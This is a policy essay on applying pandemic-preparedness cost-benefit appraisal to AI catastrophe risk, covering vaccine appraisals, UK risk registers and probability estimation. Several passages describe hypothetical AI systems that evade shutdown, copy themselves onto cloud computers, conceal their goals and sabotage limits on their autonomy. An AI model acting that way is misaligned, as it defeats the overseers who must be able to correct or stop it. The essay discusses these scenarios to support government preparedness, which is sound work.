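# Lessons from pandemic preparedness appraisal for AI catastrophe risk

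## How governments appraised pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness is what governments buy and organise before an outbreak to limit its damage, such as spare vaccine factories, drug stockpiles and laboratories that monitor for new viruses. Most of it stands idle in most years, so somebody always has to argue that it is worth the money. Economists have done this by estimating how likely a pandemic is, what it would cost and how much of that cost a given measure would prevent. Governments now face the same questions about catastrophes from advanced AI. An AI catastrophe here means mass death or lasting loss of human control caused by advanced AI, either because people misuse a system or because it acts against human intent. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is causing harm.

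### The vocabulary of appraisal

In an appraisal, a government assesses whether a measure's benefits justify its costs before deciding whether to adopt it. Many governments start from a risk register, a list of national risks scored by likelihood and impact. A register ranks risks but does not show which purchases would reduce them. It can also narrow later planning, as when British planners prepared around a single influenza scenario.

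In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst expresses costs and benefits, including lives saved, in money and compares the totals. Governments value the lives using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they attach to small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one death avoided. The name is misleading because nobody is pricing an identified person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $90 to cut their own risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $9 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $9 million.

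Appraising rare disasters also requires calculating the expected annual loss, which is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year has an expected annual loss of $20 billion, even though it costs nothing in most years. A finance ministry can compare that figure with an ordinary budget line.

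Timing also matters, because governments pay for preparedness now but benefit when a pandemic occurs. To compare future costs and benefits with present ones, analysts mark them down by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. Avoiding $100 of damage 25 years from now counts as about $38 today at a 4% rate and about $61 at 2%. Most appraisals conclude with the net present value, which is discounted benefits minus discounted costs.

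### The 2019 influenza appraisal

A few months before COVID-19 appeared, the US government published a worked example of nearly all of this, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* (2019). The Council, a White House office that advises the president on economic policy, released the study together with an executive order on influenza vaccines, according to BioCentury's *Trump administration to modernize flu vaccines via government buying power* (2019). The study had a narrow subject, the value of producing influenza vaccine faster. Manufacturers grew about 85% of American influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, which takes six months or more.

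The Council put the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year at 4%, because there had been four in a hundred years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009). This estimate rests on very few events.

To estimate the damage, the Council built four scenarios from two levels of contagiousness and two of severity. Each scenario begins with 100 infected Americans. In the less contagious scenarios, each of them infects 1.3 others on average, and about 127 million people eventually catch the virus. In the more contagious ones, each infects 1.65 others, and 188 million people catch it. The average risk of death per infection is 0.07% at the lower severity and 0.44% at the higher. The Council then added up medical bills, lost workdays at about $152 each, and deaths, which it valued by age, from $5.3 million for people over 65 to $12.3 million for those between 18 and 49.

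| Scenario | US deaths | Total cost | Of which medical care and lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less contagious, less severe | 53,674 | $413 billion | $55 billion |
| More contagious, less severe | 85,868 | $650 billion | $85 billion |
| Less contagious, more severe | 336,321 | $2.40 trillion | $159 billion |
| More contagious, more severe | 538,094 | $3.79 trillion | $250 billion |

The Council weighted the four scenarios equally and estimated an average cost of $1.81 trillion. At an annual probability of 4%, the expected annual loss is about $72 billion. The value of lives lost makes up more than nine-tenths of the average cost, so the estimate depends largely on the value assigned to each life. The Council's mildest pandemic kills fewer Americans than an ordinary influenza season, which it estimated kills 59,000 and costs $361 billion. The pandemic still costs more because its victims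 are younger and the Council put a higher value on younger lives.

The Council then estimated how much of this damage a vaccine could prevent, depending on the week it became available. It assumed that the vaccine would work as well as the one used in 2009 (62% effective under age 65, 43% above), that 80% of the population would take it, and that clinics could give 30 million doses a week. The uptake figure was optimistic, since only 27% of Americans took the 2009 vaccine. On these assumptions, a vaccine ready at the outset would be worth about $730 billion in an average pandemic. Each week of delay would cost $41 billion over the first 12 weeks and $20 billion over the next 12. Egg-based production takes 24 weeks, by which point the delay would have cost roughly the whole $730 billion. Production had to become faster before a more effective vaccine would help much, because a vaccine 30%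 more effective but just as slow would prevent almost no additional infections in three of the four combinations of contagiousness and detection date that the Council tried.

The Council multiplied the $730 billion benefit in a pandemic year by the 4% annual chance of a pandemic, which gave an expected benefit of about $29 billion a year, or roughly $90 per American. It compared that with the price of a dose: under $20 for egg-based vaccine, $23 for vaccine grown in mammalian cells, and $53 for recombinant vaccine, which manufacturers make in insect cells within six to eight weeks. Because $90 exceeds all three prices, the Council concluded that the faster methods were worth buying.

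That conclusion is probably right, but the $29 billion figure is less reliable than it looks. It is a gross benefit. The Council did not estimate the cost of building enough fast capacity for the whole country, and it did not discount. The figure also assumes that health agencies detect the virus about eight weeks before the pandemic begins. If they detect it only at the start, even an eight-week process delivers vaccine in week 8, by which time about $330 billion of the benefit would be lost, according to the Council's weekly figures. The $730 billion is the benefit of having a vaccine on day one rather than none at all. With early detection, the old egg-based vaccine would arrive around week 16, when about $160 billion of the benefit would remain on the same weekly averages. A strict appraisal of speed would subtract that amount.

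### Why firms would not build it unprompted

Despite their high value, faster vaccines had a small share of the American market in 2019, with cell-based vaccine at 10 to 15% and recombinant vaccine at 1 to 2%. The Council of Economic Advisers attributed this to a mismatch between when manufacturers earn money and when the public benefits. Manufacturers recover their investment through sales, and pandemic sales come about once every 25 years. The public benefits from being protected every year, as a householder benefits from fire insurance even in a year without a fire. No customer pays the manufacturer for that protection, so firms invest less than it is worth.

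Private insurance cannot easily fill the gap. An insurer stays solvent because few of its customers have an accident in the same year. In a pandemic nearly everyone claims at once, and an insurer able to pay them all would have to charge premiums close to the full loss. The Council added that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall one, and hardly anybody could recall the 1918 pandemic. It proposed that the government share development costs with manufacturers through partnerships and give preference to vaccines made by the faster methods when buying.

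Political pressure to keep prices low, even during a pandemic, is a further reason that COVID-19 exposed. In a working paper, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) observed that COVID-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40, while one estimate put the social value of capacity to make one course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. A fixed price per dose also pays as much for late delivery as for early delivery, although most of the social value comes from delivering early.

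### The appraisal of vaccine capacity after COVID-19

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023, journal version) evaluates a proposal to build spare vaccine factories before the next pandemic, enough to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus. Three economists, one of them at the International Monetary Fund, wrote the paper. No government commissioned it as a formal appraisal, but it follows the same steps and takes them further.

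Glennerster and colleagues estimated the probability from a much longer record than the Council used, a catalogue of 476 epidemics of all causes since 1600, of which 271 have usable data on deaths and duration. They used the four centuries of data to estimate how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the most recent 20 years, seven of which had a detectable epidemic, to estimate how often epidemics occur under modern medicine. Together, these estimates imply that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year.

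The historical record cannot show how bad the worst pandemic could be, so Glennerster and colleagues had to choose a maximum severity. They used the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year. This choice, which they called conservative, is one of the most consequential in the paper.

The estimated loss of $712 billion a year combines deaths, lost economic output and lost schooling. Each death is valued at $1.3 million, which is far below the values used in the United States because it is a worldwide average. Lost output is estimated from a line fitted to five epidemics (the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19), on which a pandemic ten times as deadly does about three times the economic damage. Lost schooling is assumed to be a fixed proportion of lost output, at the ratio seen in COVID-19. A later chapter by Glennerster, Che and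 colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, attributes 73% of the total to deaths, 16% to lost output and 11% to lost schooling.

The $712 billion is the constant yearly payment with the same present value as the model's expected losses, which grow by 1.6% a year along with incomes. It is therefore not quite an expected annual loss as defined above. The working paper's formula implies an expected loss of about $427 billion in the first year. Dividing that by the discount rate minus the growth rate (4% − 1.6% = 2.4%) gives a present value of $17.8 trillion for losses from all future pandemics. A 2% discount rate would shrink the divisor to 0.4% and make the present value about six times as large.

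Glennerster and colleagues weigh this against a programme that would cost about $60 billion up front. Replacing equipment, which wears out at 8% a year, adds about $5 billion annually. Manufacturers can rent the factories to make routine vaccines between pandemics, and the programme saves $32 billion of rushed construction once a pandemic begins, so the present value of its costs is $50 billion. Its benefits are $785 billion, which gives an expected net present value of $735 billion.

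Glennerster and colleagues put the net present value of building vaccine capacity in advance at $735 billion, and that of building it late, as the world did in 2020, at $231 billion. For a government choosing whether to act now, the relevant figure is the $504 billion difference, almost all of which comes from reaching 70% coverage about seven months sooner. They counted only the next serious pandemic, and assumed that vaccines could prevent at most half of the harm that remains after other measures.

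Building early remains the better choice under a range of assumptions. Glennerster and colleagues found that the gain falls from $504 billion to $293 billion if pandemics are half as likely, and to $328 billion at a 6% discount rate. It rises to $1.05 trillion at a 2% rate and to $1.26 trillion without the cap on severity. Pandemics would have to be 20 times less likely before waiting became the better choice. For an official who distrusts the 1% figure, this threshold is more useful than the $504 billion estimate because it shows how large an error would reverse the decision.

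### What the two appraisals count

| | Council of Economic Advisers | Glennerster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Pandemic influenza, United States | Any pandemic, worldwide |
| Yearly probability | 4%, mild pandemics included | About 1% for COVID-19's severity or worse |
| Value of a statistical life | $5.3–12.3 million, by age | $1.3 million |
| Losses counted | Deaths, medical care, workdays lost to illness | Deaths, total lost output, lost schooling |
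| Compared with | No vaccine | Building capacity once the pandemic starts |
| Programme cost | Not estimated | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year |
| Discount rate | None | 4% |
| Result | $29 billion a year, gross | $504 billion gain over waiting, net |

These differences can affect an appraisal's result more than the subject matter does. Glennerster and colleagues also ran their model for a programme undertaken by the United States alone and found a gain of $61 billion over waiting. The Council's $29 billion a year, treated as a permanent stream and discounted at 4%, is worth about $730 billion today. Two careful appraisals of fast vaccines for the same country therefore differ more than tenfold, even without any disagreement about virology. The Council's figure is gross and covers every future pandemic, while the $61 billion is net and covers only the next one. The single-country runs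 also hold the cost of deaths per head at the world average, according to a footnote in the working paper, although the source of the $1.3 million figure puts the American value at $7.2 million. Readers of an AI risk appraisal should look for choices of this kind before arguing about the probability.

COVID-19 changed several of the inputs, most importantly the cost of people avoiding one another. The Council had recognised that healthy people might stay away from work, but it had no reliable estimate of the cost and left it out. That cost turned out to be trillions of dollars. In the data that Glennerster and colleagues assembled for their working paper, COVID-19 cost the world 3.6% of output a year and the 1918 influenza cost 2.0%, though the 1918 virus killed a far larger share of humanity. School closures, which the Council did not consider, may have cost between $10 trillion and $17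 trillion in future earnings.

Later estimates also covered pathogens of every kind, whereas the 4% figure counted only influenza and so excluded coronaviruses. The bottleneck changed too. In 2019 the Council described one kind of mRNA vaccine as a promising method that had worked in mice. Two years later mRNA vaccines were in mass production, and factory space was scarce. Glennerster and colleagues note that nine months after regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines, fewer than half the world's people and only 8% of Africans had received one.

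The Council was right that speed was very valuable, but it considered too narrow a range of measures. Two years later, the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021) pointed out that the study had not covered how to detect a new strain sooner, how to speed up regulators, or what to do in the months before a vaccine exists, including masks, test kits, contact tracing and when a lockdown makes sense. Glennerster and colleagues also limited their calculation to vaccines, though they argued that the same logic extends to drugs and protective equipment.

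### Where AI differs

Four differences between pandemics and AI affect whether this method can be applied to AI. AI has no record of past catastrophes, so an appraiser cannot count them as the Council counted four pandemics. Developers create the risk through decisions about what to build and release, whereas no company profits from making the next influenza virus more capable. The loss from an AI catastrophe may be unrecoverable, meaning that society could not return to its earlier course, whereas both vaccine appraisals assume that the economy survives and add up the damage to it. An AI catastrophe may also come without a warning event, which is a smaller disaster or near miss that leaves time to act.

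## Choosing which scenarios to appraise

Appraisers have to choose which disaster to study before they can estimate how likely it is or how much damage it would cause. In the United Kingdom, this choice largely determined what the country prepared for. For years before COVID-19, influenza was the only pandemic in the government's risk assessments, and officials had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic when one arrived.

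The fullest account of how this happened is Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory investigation that can compel documents and sworn testimony. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She found five flaws in how officials assessed risk, including that they neglected prevention and knock-on effects. The first she listed was their reliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood.

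### One scenario per risk

The government assesses national emergencies in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, a single severe but plausible version of the risk for planners to prepare for. In guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as an exhibit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment, explained that it used only one scenario per risk to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. Because the scenarios were at a similar level of severity, officials could put a flood and a bombing on the same chart.

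Planners can mistake a scenario written to rank risks for a prediction of what will happen. Dame Deirdre Hine raised this worry in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, and Hallett agreed.

For infectious disease, officials kept one scenario for an influenza pandemic and another for a small outbreak of some other new infection dangerous enough to need specialist care.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | Other new infection: deaths | Other new infection: other casualties |
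|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, planners assumed that influenza would kill 4,100 times as many people as any other new infection. Such an assumption determines which measures look worth buying. A measure that halved deaths from a new coronavirus would save 100 lives per outbreak in the 2019 scenario, but 410,000 if the virus spread and killed like the planners' influenza. The larger figure would easily justify a national contact-tracing system that would be hard to justify for 100 lives. The 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the small outbreak, and Hallett found that officials had not considered an outbreak that needed tracing on a pandemic scale. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland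 adopted the same approach to risk, so none of them provided an independent check on the error.

### How SARS became the template

The figure of 200 deaths came from SARS, a coronavirus that caused an international outbreak in 2002 and 2003. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the health department, judged that a new infection of this general kind was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The risk assessment still required numbers, and the department based them only on SARS.

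Hallett called this a significant error. SARS did not spread well enough to cause a pandemic, so a scenario modelled on it excluded a coronavirus pandemic. The experts had said they could not estimate the impact, but six years later the assessment still listed the impact as 200 deaths.

The assessments were also falsely reassuring. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly included the claim that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not produce it, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. The Inquiry did receive an interim plan from 2003, which a health agency had written to coordinate its own response, and a 2014 plan, which another agency had marked as internal, for MERS, a related coronavirus.

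Some witnesses and departments described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagreed, holding that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. She did not fault officials for ranking influenza first, as experts across the Western world also did, and she accepted that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. But officials lacked a third scenario, for a new pathogen that could spread as widely as influenza.

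### The cost of planning for more

Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the narrow approach before the Inquiry. She argued that no government can plan for everything. The system was supposed to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly in an emergency. Planning for several pandemics would have taken too many people, and the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

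This argument has some merit. The current register has 95 entries, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), so three scenarios for each would mean writing and updating 285. But officials can only adapt capabilities that exist, and the UK had no testing and tracing system that it could scale up. The government virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy when it first faced COVID-19. Hammond's argument is also much stronger against writing many scenarios for every risk than against adding one for a risk that officials already ranked among the most serious.

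In 2021 the secretariat commissioned the *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Academy recommended using a range of scenarios for every risk, to explore uncertainty and show what further planning each risk needs. Hallett heard the same view from several scientists, including Sir Patrick Vallance and Sir Christopher Whitty, the government's chief scientific and medical advisers during the pandemic. The Academy repeated the recommendation for a wider readership in *Building resilience* (2023), where it also advised focusing on impact. It argued that priorities should not be based mainly on likelihood, because officials cannot assess likelihood with the same confidence for every risk.

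Officials can follow this last piece of advice and still use cost-benefit analysis, which relies on probabilities, if they choose which scenarios to examine by impact and consider probability when they decide how much to spend. Before COVID-19, a scenario had to pass a likelihood threshold to enter the assessment, so officials might never have weighed an unlikely but terrible event.

The government has since corrected its disease scenario. The pandemic entry in the 2026 register is "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen nobody has yet identified. Planners assume it makes up to half the population ill and put its chance at 5 to 25% over five years. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) adds detail, with separate scenarios for respiratory, gastrointestinal, insect-borne and other threats.

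The government has been slower to change the rule that produced the mistake. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report from July, acknowledges that the old pandemic scenario was based on influenza and says planning now covers all five routes of transmission. But it still describes one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. In an update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) had promised to review how to give additional scenarios more prominence, and had begun work with the Academy on a pilot that tests the country's capabilities against a broader range. It took COVID-19 to show that the pandemic scenario was wrong. AI has had no comparable disaster, so a bad AI scenario could stay in use for much longer.

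### Where the UK's registers put AI

The UK government divides national risks into acute and chronic. Its guide defines acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and chronic risks as continuous problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), where the use and capability of AI is one of 26 entries.

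In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. However, the Cabinet Office uses the National Security Risk Assessment to plan for the most severe risks, and it has written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk. A scenario in another department's register need not lead to such a plan.

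The government treats climate change as a chronic risk, but floods and heatwaves have their own acute entries, each with a scenario and a score. The register lacks the equivalent for AI, which would be an acute entry for each kind of sudden disaster that AI could cause. So far AI has entered the acute register mainly through cyberattacks, which are also the example the government's guide uses when it discusses AI. The seven risks that the government added in July 2026 (Defence Online, 2026) do not include loss of control of an AI system. They cover a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a failure of digital systems, interference in democracy, disruption to criminal justice and damage to the gas network.

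The government requires departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they own. That should work well for an existing entry such as an attack on the water supply, but loss of control has no acute entry for a department to update.

The chronic label fits part of the danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* separates sudden from gradual loss of control. In the gradual kind, people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, which is a chronic risk by the government's definition. Sudden loss of control would be an emergency. Lawmakers elsewhere have found loss of control concrete enough to write into California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

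Critics have also blamed the register's numerical limits. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and officials assess non-malicious risks over five years. The lowest likelihood band in the 2026 guide is "below 0.2%", with no stated minimum, although officials leave "highly unlikely extremes" out of their scenarios without defining the phrase numerically.

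A floor of 1 in 100,000 a year would exclude very little. Over five years that is about 0.005%, one-fortieth of the lowest band's upper limit. Published estimates for AI are far higher. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10 to 20%, in the same band as disease X. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, found at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm over five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Its definition of catastrophe included any loss above $100 billion, less than a quarter of what the Council of Economic Advisers expected from its mildest influenza pandemic, so these are not all estimates of mass death. Other experts find loss of control implausible. Still, the chronic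 label, much more than any likelihood floor, keeps loss of control out of emergency planning.

The time limit matters more for misuse. An AI-assisted biological attack is malicious, so officials look only two years ahead. If the attack depended on AI capabilities that arrive in 2029, officials would not consider it until 2027, which leaves little time to build anything.

### Scenarios without likelihoods

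A month before the new register came out, another part of the British government, the Government Office for Science, published a very different exercise, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It describes five ways the world could look in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The office treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them, and more data would not settle the matter.

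The office first built the set in 2023. Its staff identified five important and highly uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and whether people could control it, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 possible combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and added labour displacement as a sixth factor. It scores each factor from 1 to 5, and a higher security score means safer systems.

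| Scenario | Capability | Security | Human control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | AI agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting documents |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems have evaded shutdown, gathered resources and caused service outages |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems mostly act as intended, though global enforcement of standards is difficult |
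| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems mostly act as intended, but people override them less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system conceals its goals, controls critical systems and sabotages limits on its autonomy |

This partly answers Hammond's worry about capacity. The office reduced 32 possibilities to five by choosing scenarios that differ from one another, without having to decide which was most likely.

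People lose control of AI systems in both the Take-Off and Open Frontier scenarios, even though Open Frontier has slower progress and the lowest capability score. An official who doubts forecasts of very rapid progress therefore still has a reason to plan for loss of control. The government's own loss-of-control scenarios also fall within the register's five-year horizon for non-malicious risks, which runs from July 2026 to mid-2031.

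The scenarios are less useful for planning an emergency response because they describe whole societies, including jobs and trade, and lack the casualty figures and hour-by-hour sequence that a planner would need. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticised the office for exploring possible worlds without working out what government would have to do in them. An appraiser would have to take an event from one of these worlds, such as the rogue systems in Open Frontier, and add the number of people affected, the speed of the harm and the cost.

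### Which AI scenario could play influenza's part

Influenza crowded out other pandemics partly because there were good reasons to plan for it. It had caused pandemics before, so planners had evidence to work from, and the health department already had a strategy for it. A cyberattack is the AI scenario most likely to crowd out others in the same way. Cyberattacks are a real danger with plenty of recent cases, and existing agencies know they are responsible for dealing with them. Some of the cyber scenarios in the 2026 register could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Misuse of AI in biology is another candidate, because the register already has entries for biological attacks and health agencies have long experience of outbreaks.

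Loss of control would then be in the same position as the "other new infection". Officials could keep treating it only as a chronic risk or as a matter for a separate register. Or they could give it an acute entry based on incidents that have already happened, as the health department did with SARS. The result might look like Slow Burn, in which an AI agent deletes some files and annoys its operator. That would probably be worse than having no entry, because ministers would see loss of control on the register with a modest score, and nobody would have prepared for a system that resists being switched off.

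Preparing for cyberattacks and biological misuse would help somewhat against a misaligned AI system. The Government Office for Science warns that such a system could itself use cyber or scientific capabilities to cause harm, so secure networks and fast vaccines would be useful whether a person or an AI system was behind the attack. But vaccines and backup systems would not stop the AI system itself. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To stop it, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and the government would need the legal power to make cloud companies shut the model down.

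Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure how much a government could improvise, using 29 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biology and cyberattacks. For each, they judged which government capabilities the crisis would require and whether a competent government could field them without specific preparation. The shortfall was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. These numbers are very preliminary, since the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because governments regularly deal with outbreaks and cyberattacks but have never dealt with a rogue AI system on a large scale. If it is right, a government that leaves loss of control out of its plans will find it harder to improvise a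 response than one that leaves out biology or cyberattacks.

A government could also make the opposite mistake and plan only for Take-Off. In Open Frontier, states and criminals can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and anyone can download many of the available models and remove their safeguards. A plan that only considers one country controlling one superhuman system would leave the government poorly prepared for that scenario.

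### Finding the gap early

Some of the checks that would have exposed the influenza mistake take little effort and need no forecast. The easiest is to ask to see the plan. The risk assessments referred to a national SARS plan for over a decade, and if a parliamentary committee had insisted on seeing it, the committee would probably have found that nobody could produce it. A committee could now ask to see the government's plan for an AI system that its operator cannot shut down, and which official would be in charge on the first day.

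An appraiser can also look for the assumption that keeps a scenario's estimated damage low. Planners could expect 200 deaths from a new coronavirus only if it spread no better than SARS. In a loss-of-control scenario, this is likely to be the assumption that the operator can always turn the system off. The appraiser should estimate the damage again without that assumption. If the estimate rises a thousandfold, as it would have for the coronavirus, the government needs good evidence for the assumption before relying on it.

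The Government Office for Science recommends testing each policy against all five of its scenarios. A plan might deal with the cyberattacks in Open Frontier but not the rogue systems in the same scenario, a gap much like the one in the influenza plans. The office also asks departments to decide what to measure to find out which future is approaching. For loss of control, they might track how often AI systems evade shutdown, acquire computing resources or copy themselves without permission.

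Such a count could mislead. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals, incidents seem isolated, and each fix appears to work. Officials who saw few incidents could not tell from the count alone whether the systems were safe or hiding their behaviour, so a low count would be a weak reason to drop loss of control from the list.

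## Estimating probability when there are no past cases

After choosing a scenario, an appraiser has to estimate how likely it is. Governments estimated the likelihood of a pandemic by counting past ones, of which there were very few. When Matt Hancock became the UK's health secretary in July 2018, a senior official told him in a briefing note that a pandemic had a 3% likelihood in any given year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century". The same sentence, which Hallett quotes in her report, gave the impact of the reasonable worst-case scenario as 750,000 deaths.

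The 3% is the annual chance of any influenza pandemic, but the 750,000 is the death toll of an exceptionally bad one. Multiplying them gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is right only if every pandemic is that bad. If one pandemic in a century kills 750,000 people in the UK and two milder ones kill 40,000 each, the total is 830,000 deaths, or 8,300 a year, so the multiplication overstates the expected toll nearly threefold. The Council of Economic Advisers avoided this mistake by averaging its four scenarios before multiplying by the probability.

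### How much a few pandemics can show

The count also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. The American estimate of 4% a year came from four pandemics in a century. If pandemics strike independently at a constant rate, a true rate of 1.1 per century would produce four or more in only 2.5% of centuries, and a rate of 10.2 would produce four or fewer just as rarely. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 1% to 10% a year. For the three pandemics behind the British figure, it runs from 0.6% to 8.8%.

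A range this wide can change a decision. The Council valued fast vaccine at about $90 per American per year and compared that with the price of a dose. At the bottom of the interval, the benefit is about $24, barely more than the $23 price of the vaccine grown in mammalian cells and less than the $53 price of the recombinant one. At the top, the benefit is about $230, more than either price.

A longer record helps somewhat. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled the catalogue of epidemics that Glennerster and colleagues later used. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per thousand people worldwide. They estimated how intensity varies using only epidemics before 1946, because vaccines and drugs cut many later ones short.

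The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so no single rate fits the whole period. Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a yearly chance of about 1 in 91 around that time. At the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics, the yearly chance is 1 in 400. The British worst case, in which just over 1% of the population dies, is roughly comparable to 1918. If 1 in 400 is right, 3% is about twelve times too high for it.

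The estimated frequency of epidemics like COVID-19 depends on what counts as similar. Marani and colleagues estimated one every 59 years based on the deaths that occurred. When they assumed that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other controls, the interval lengthened to 209 years. Glennerster and colleagues used the same catalogue and estimated about 1% a year, or roughly one every 100 years, which is between those two figures.

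### Why the average loss is unstable

Epidemic losses are heavy-tailed, so extreme events become rarer only slowly as they get worse. On the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in intensity adds about twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total grows without limit as more extreme epidemics are included.

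Such a distribution has no finite average unless the analyst sets an upper limit, and raising the limit tenfold roughly doubles the average. This is why Glennerster and colleagues' results depended so much on the maximum severity they chose. An average of past events is also unreliable, because one enormous epidemic can outweigh all the others combined, and a record that happens to lack one will make the risk look far too small.

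Losses from AI may well be heavy-tailed, as pandemic losses are, because software can also spread across the world. But nobody has the data to estimate the distribution of these losses.

### What a clean record shows

The fact that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years.

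For AI, the upper bound on the annual probability of catastrophe depends almost entirely on the starting date. The bound is 4% if we count the about 70 years since the field began in the 1950s, but the exact formula gives 53% if we count only the four years since ChatGPT's release.

Neither bound is very reliable, because the rule assumes that the chance of a catastrophe stays constant. The software of 1970 could not have caused one however long people ran it, so we can't infer anything about today's systems from its clean record. Pandemic statistics have a milder version of this problem, as the ninefold variation in epidemics shows. But the viruses of 1918 and 2019 worked in broadly similar ways, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every year. Appraisers therefore have to rely on substitutes for a historical frequency, most of which involve asking people for their estimates.

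### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They gave different respondents different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
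|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median probability was twice as high. An appraiser also has to choose between the median and the mean, and for the first version the choice changes the expected loss threefold. The first two versions have no end date, so nobody can turn their answers into a yearly probability.

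Small changes in presentation can matter much more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, with much lower estimates when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers are probably harder to sway, but nobody has shown by how much.

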